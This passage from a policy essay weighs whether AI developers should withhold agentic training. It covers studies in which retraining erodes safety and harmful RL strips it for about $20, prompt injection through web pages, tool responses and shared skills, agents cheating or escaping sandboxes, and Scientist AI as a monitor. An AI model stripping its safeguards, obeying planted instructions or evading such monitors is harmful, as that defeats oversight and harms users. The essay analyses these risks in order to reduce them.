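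The cause is a conflict between two kinds of training. Search training rewards queries that closely match the question, because these tend to find the answer. Safety training had taught the model to write queries that depart from the question when it was harmful. Over 200 training steps, accuracy rose while searches under the prompt became less safe. The effect was larger with GRPO, which gives every word in a successful attempt the same credit, than with PPO, an older algorithm.

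Yang and colleagues repaired the damage with only 0.3% more compute. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with harmful queries, and reduced the reward when a query moved towards it. This restored the original level of safety without lowering accuracy. Much of the work of preserving a model's safety therefore takes a third party almost no extra compute, but it first has to test for a problem that doesn't appear in normal use.

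Removing safety training on purpose is even easier. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful RL through a commercial service can undo it for as little as $20.

Hahm and Yang's experiments resemble some forms of withholding. In both, the original developer had taught a chat model to refuse, and someone else then added agentic training. The results suggest that a developer who withholds agentic training can't rely on chat refusals to protect the agents that others build. They don't show whether safety training designed for agents would last better. The safety tasks that appear to have improved Mythos 5 were part of its RL, and a third party that continued training with only ordinary task rewards would no longer reinforce what the model learned from them.

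### The missing experiment

None of these studies retrains a safety-trained agent and a base model in the same way and compares the results, which would come closest to showing what a third party inherits from a careful developer. Yang and colleagues include base models only as a lower bound for safety and don't give them the search training.

An experiment could start from a single base model and make four versions of it.

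| Starting version | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Base model | A developer that withholds all post-training |
| Chat model trained to refuse harmful requests | A developer that withholds only agentic training |
| Agent without safety training for agents | A careless rival's release |
| Agent with safety training for agents | A careful developer's release |

An independent team would then retrain all four on the same long, harmless tasks, with no safety data. Before and after retraining, the team would measure how often each version uses tools to complete harmful tasks, obeys instructions hidden in web pages, and cheats or breaks out of its sandbox when a task is impossible. Some scenarios should, as far as possible, give no sign of being a test.

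The team should compare the versions after equal amounts of training, and again after training each one until it reaches the same score on harmless work. The second comparison is needed because, with equal training, the base model would probably end up a weaker agent and might look safe only because it fails at harmful tasks, as Qwen did before Hahm and colleagues trained it. A third party that starts from a finished agent may need only a little extra training for its own product, which may do less damage to what the model has already learned. Repeating the experiment with larger amounts of training would show how quickly the inherited safety declines.

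If the careful developer's agent remained clearly safer after retraining, releasing it would make even the retrained copies safer, and the case against withholding would be stronger. If all four versions ended up equally harmful at equal ability, the developer's safety training would protect only the people who use its agent unchanged. Releasing the trained agent would then only save time and money for those who retrain it.

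A modest version of this test is possible now. Z.ai has published the base model that Prime Intellect used and its own finished version of that model, and Ai2's method of copying an agent's work would keep retraining costs low. But Z.ai's finished model may have received too little agent safety training for the test to be fair. Anthropic has a better pair in the two branches of Mythos 5, which differ mainly in how much agent safety training they received. It could give both the same further training on harmless tasks and see whether the difference between them persists.

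## What could a developer do besides withholding or full release?

A careful developer has options between leaving out agentic training and releasing a finished agent to everyone. It can build a different kind of model and restrict access to it, keep its agent private but publish the tools for making agents safe, or release a safer agent openly so that fewer people use worse ones. It can also stop making its models more capable, in which case it matters less who trains them to act.

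### A predictor without goals

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI that is meant to be highly intelligent without being an agent. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. Removing any one pillar should make a system much less dangerous, so LawZero limits affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence.

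The core of the system is a predictor that takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and estimates the probability that it is true. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to predict what people would write next, and people write with purposes of their own. LawZero therefore labels most sentences in its training text as claims somebody made, with the source and date, and labels only items such as measurements, proofs and program outputs as facts. If thousands of web pages say the Earth is flat, the predictor has to account for why people wrote that and estimate the probability that they are right.

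LawZero also requires "consequence invariance", which means that nothing in the predictor's training may depend on what its predictions cause. A Brazil player who has to predict how his team will do in the World Cup can make sure he is right by predicting defeat and then losing on purpose. A model could learn to do the same if training rewarded it for how things turned out after its predictions. LawZero rules out such feedback, including the kind of RL that produces today's agents. Developers may not even choose between two saved versions of the predictor by checking which did better in use. The predictor can still forecast the effects of an action, or of its own answers, from what it has learned about causes.

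Ordinary software around the predictor decides whether to release an answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates the chance at 55%. Before replying, the software has the predictor estimate how much seeing that number would raise the chance of harm. If the estimate is 30%, the software withholds the prediction.

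Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If we group all the predictors that random starting values could produce by how well they meet the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards harm. Those are plausibility arguments, and nobody has measured either number for a real system. The proof also doesn't cover misuse, hijacking, honest mistakes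 or the safety of any agent built around the predictor.

Fornasiere and colleagues concede that a model of human text "can easily be given goal-directedness" through a scaffold, instruction tuning or RL. Scientist AI, a proposal by Bengio's team, has a similar weakness. According to the team's 2025 summary, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, bad actors could turn it into an unguarded agent. The method amounts to Ucar's oracle loop, which would work better with a better predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail.

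LawZero therefore wants access restricted and regulated. Members of the public could ask only about facts, not about what an expert chemist would do in their position. As long as the weights stay private, these limits make it hard for third parties to turn the model into an agent, but they don't affect the agents that rivals sell. If LawZero published the weights, anyone could remove the limits or add RL, and the proof would no longer apply.

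Scientist AI could also reduce harm from other companies' agents. Its predictor could check each action an agent proposes and block those likely to cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends using it this way, as one layer among several partly independent controls. Bengio expects such a monitor to need less computing power than the agent it watches, because it only has to predict harm. But less careful developers, whose agents most need a monitor, may be the least likely to install one.

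Bengio now wants to use the predictor to build an agent as well as a monitor. The predictor would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely. If that works, LawZero will be a careful developer with its own way of making agents, and will no longer be an example of withholding.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises two objections. A system restricted to answering questions could still reply to "How can cancer be cured?" with a plan that includes building an agent. Such a system would also fall behind those that can experiment, because data alone often can't reveal whether one thing causes another or both have a common cause. A commenter replied that simple assumptions help a lot, for example that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Bengio expects the predictor to reason better than ordinary models because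 its training encourages it to look for causes. LawZero plans to compare small models trained this way with small models trained the ordinary way. It had raised only about $35 million from donors by the time of the interview, and a frontier-scale version would cost billions.

Even a predictor that knew as much as the best agents might lose customers to them. A commenter on Wiblin's summary of the interview imagined two armies, one whose AI tells soldiers where to aim and one whose AI fires the gun. Companies would face a similar choice between an excellent adviser and a whole staff of artificial workers. For a developer acting alone, this objection is more serious than the doubts about causes, because it applies even if the predictor works as LawZero hopes. Another commenter thought Scientist AI would be more promising after a global ban on superintelligent AI, when it would no longer have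 to compete with agents.

### Publishing the means of making agents safe

A developer can keep its agent private and publish the training data, practice environments and monitors that others need to make their own agents safer. If third parties use these, the harm from their agents falls.

Several groups argue for this kind of openness, though not specifically for withholding agents. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) says Ai2's fully open releases include training data and code as well as weights. In Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough*, James Landay complains that nearly all American and Chinese labs publish enough for people to run a model but not enough to trust or improve it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, lists 16 unsolved problems and calls for open research methods and evaluations.

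Outside researchers use published safety material. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes training tool-using agents on Agent-SafetyBench, a public collection from 2024 with 349 simulated environments and about 2,000 tasks. Some tasks are harmful, some harmless, and some can be done either safely or dangerously. In others, an attacker has planted instructions in a tool's response. A language model compared pairs of attempts to supply the training signal, so nobody had to label each step as safe or unsafe. A small team could copy this method cheaply, but it would need a different test to find out whether its agent had become safer in general.

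For chat, *HARC* (2026) uses several public safety datasets, including WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) uses more than 30,000 published comparisons between answers and Llama Guard 4, an open model from Meta that flags unsafe requests and replies.

But these users are all safety researchers. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak were already public in 2024, yet Prime Intellect listed no safety data when it described INTELLECT-3 a year later. Cost can't have been the main obstacle for a team that spent about $2 million on computing. So safety data published separately probably won't reach builders who aren't looking for it.

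Including the safety data in something builders already want may work better. Ai2 put 150,000 safety examples into Dolci-Instruct, a general mixture of 2.15 million conversations that it used for its Olmo 3 models. Anyone who trains an assistant on the mixture also gives it safety training, unless they make an effort to remove the safety examples. A developer could do the same for agents by mixing hijacking attempts and impossible tasks into a popular set of coding exercises.

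Suppose published safety material made third parties' agents only twice as harmful as the careful developer's instead of four times, whether or not the developer also released its agent. The break-even level of displacement would rise from 32.5% to 55%, so withholding would become the better choice for a developer that expects half the use to move to third parties. But practice environments teach agents both to complete tasks and to behave safely, so publishing them also makes agents easier to build. If displacement rose from 50% to 60% as a result, release would be better again.

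Some safety material is also dangerous to publish. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tests agents with risky "skills", add-on instructions that people share on public sites, and finds that agents often follow them. Attackers could use the same collection to learn which attacks work, so researchers must apply for access to the raw data and promise not to pass it on or use it against real systems. These terms are reasonable, but they keep the data out of public training mixtures, through which it would reach the most builders.

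### Putting good habits into the base model

If third parties won't add safety training, a developer can try to include some of it in pretraining, which they can't skip. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models pretrained on more text about AI behaving well were better aligned than the comparison models.

The researchers then tested whether the difference lasted by giving all four versions of their model the same post-training. They trained each version on two passes through a mixture based on Dolci-Instruct, about 4 billion tokens in total, and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, 26,000 of them about safety. The versions that had earlier been trained on positive text about AI were still better aligned.

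This is encouraging for a developer that plans to release only a base model, because third parties would inherit the model's good behavior. That could make their agents less harmful without making them easier to build. But the experiment represents a fairly responsible third party, whose post-training included plenty of safety examples and no long tasks with tools. A careless builder would leave out the safety examples and reward the model only for finishing tasks. Nobody knows how much of the effect would survive such training or a deliberate attempt to remove it.

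LawZero deals with the same problem differently, by labelling claims. It presents every story as something somebody wrote, so that the model learns about bad behaviour without imitating it. Adding stories about well-behaved AI is much easier for an ordinary developer because it doesn't require a new way of training.

### Releasing a safer agent to crowd out worse ones

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Simon Hedlin (2026) argues for competing with less safe open models instead of leaving the market to them. He notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and he expects them to keep spreading to other countries if American developers withdraw. Closed models can't replace them, because many customers want something cheaper that they can modify and run on their own computers with private data. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight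 models a national priority.

He thinks America is well placed to do this because it leads in safety research and hosts an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. American developers could work out how to remove dangerous abilities from open models and how to build safeguards that are hard to strip, then spread these methods through their releases. He compares sharing the methods with China to how America helped the Soviet Union, and later Russia, with nuclear safety. He also thinks the two governments would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both countries had frontier open models, because otherwise China might see an American proposal as an attempt to cripple its industry.

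Hedlin has three proposals for paying for such models:

- The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American laboratories whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery.
- Agencies that benefit from running and customising their own models would prefer secure American open models when they buy AI.
- Leading closed laboratories would sell open-weight laboratories the right to train on their models' outputs.

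Selling training rights is the option most relevant to agentic training. A careful company could pass on its agent's safe behavior along with its skills, and the contract could require the buyer to test for both. But such sales would also speed up the spread of agentic ability, which withholding is meant to slow.

The main objection is that users can strip the safeguards, which Hedlin admits is often easy. Bengio (2025) points out in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that bad actors don't always need to retrain a model, because they can delete the lines of code that impose safety conditions. Hedlin hopes for safeguards that are hard to strip, but the research needed to build them hasn't yet succeeded.

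How much the objection matters depends on who would use the model and how capable it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people use open-weight agents and each person's agent causes 4 units of harm. A developer then releases a safer open agent that causes 1 unit per user. Sixty people switch to it, but six of them strip its safeguards and cause as much harm as before. Total harm still falls from 400 units to 238, because the other 54 keep the safeguards. The benefit disappears only if the stripped agent is so capable that those six people cause at least 31 units each.

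That seems unlikely for everyday accidents, but it is quite possible if one of the six wants to attack a hospital and the new agent is much better at hacking than anything people could already download. An open release therefore makes most sense when the agent is safer than existing open agents but no better at dangerous tasks. Hedlin's payments might work against this, since a reward for frontier performance would encourage laboratories to make open models more capable. The government could avoid the problem by paying for safety improvements in models whose dangerous abilities don't exceed those of models already public.

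A developer can also offer its agent only as a hosted service. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access between fully open and fully closed, and criticises treating openness as a goal in itself. For agents, this could mean selling online access to the agent while publishing the weights of a version without agentic training. Ordinary customers would then have less reason to switch to a worse agent, and nobody could easily retrain the careful one. If other agents are four times as harmful, hosting lowers the break-even threshold from 32.5% to 25%, which makes withholding harder to justify.

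Hosting also lets a developer withdraw an agent, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all its customers worldwide. The incident also gives some customers a reason to prefer open models, since a government order can take a hosted agent away from them overnight. And people whom a hosted service would refuse will still look for open weights.

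### Limiting capability instead of agency

Christiano would have preferred a norm against building very capable models over a norm against training them to act. If nobody builds a model that could cause a catastrophe, it matters much less who trains agents or how carefully they do it. A limit on capability reduces the harm from every developer's agents, careful or not. It also protects against people who deliberately strip safeguards, as long as retraining can't add the missing ability.

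Under such a limit, developers would probably do more agentic training, because it would be one of the few ways left to improve their products. Christiano accepted this because he thought making a model of fixed size more useful was far less risky than building a larger one, and might even make hidden bad goals less likely. People who consider RL itself the main danger would see the extra training as a serious flaw in the limit.

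Limits on size were also easier to defend in 2023, when most computing went into pretraining. Lambert cites estimates that post-training and RL have since overtaken pretraining at two leading companies. A limit that counted only pretraining would miss gains like those Moonshot made by training Kimi K3 further. If the limit counted all training, regulators would have to track several companies' work on the same weights, and they would still miss cheap copying like that used by Ai2 for its coding agent. Regulators could test finished models instead, but a third party might later bring out abilities that the tests didn't find.

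Politics may be a bigger obstacle. Bengio said in 2025 that he hoped people would stop AI from becoming more capable, but that they were very unlikely to. He therefore works on removing harmful intentions. Christiano wanted to limit ability and doubted that a very intelligent system could be safe otherwise, but Bengio thinks the right training can keep intelligence separate from goals.

If Bengio is right, there is less reason to limit a predictor's capability for fear that it will develop goals by accident. People could still misuse the predictor, so he also wants an international agreement. Countries that signed it would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and promise not to use it to dominate others. Some form of verification would let them cooperate without trusting one another.

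A developer that limits its own models' capabilities has the same problem as one that withholds agentic training, because customers can go to a rival unless rivals agree to the same limits. It can still limit only the weights it publishes. If those weights are less capable than ones that are already public, third parties gain little by retraining them, whether or not the developer included agentic training. The developer can still sell its more capable agents as a hosted service, where it can watch for misuse and turn them off.
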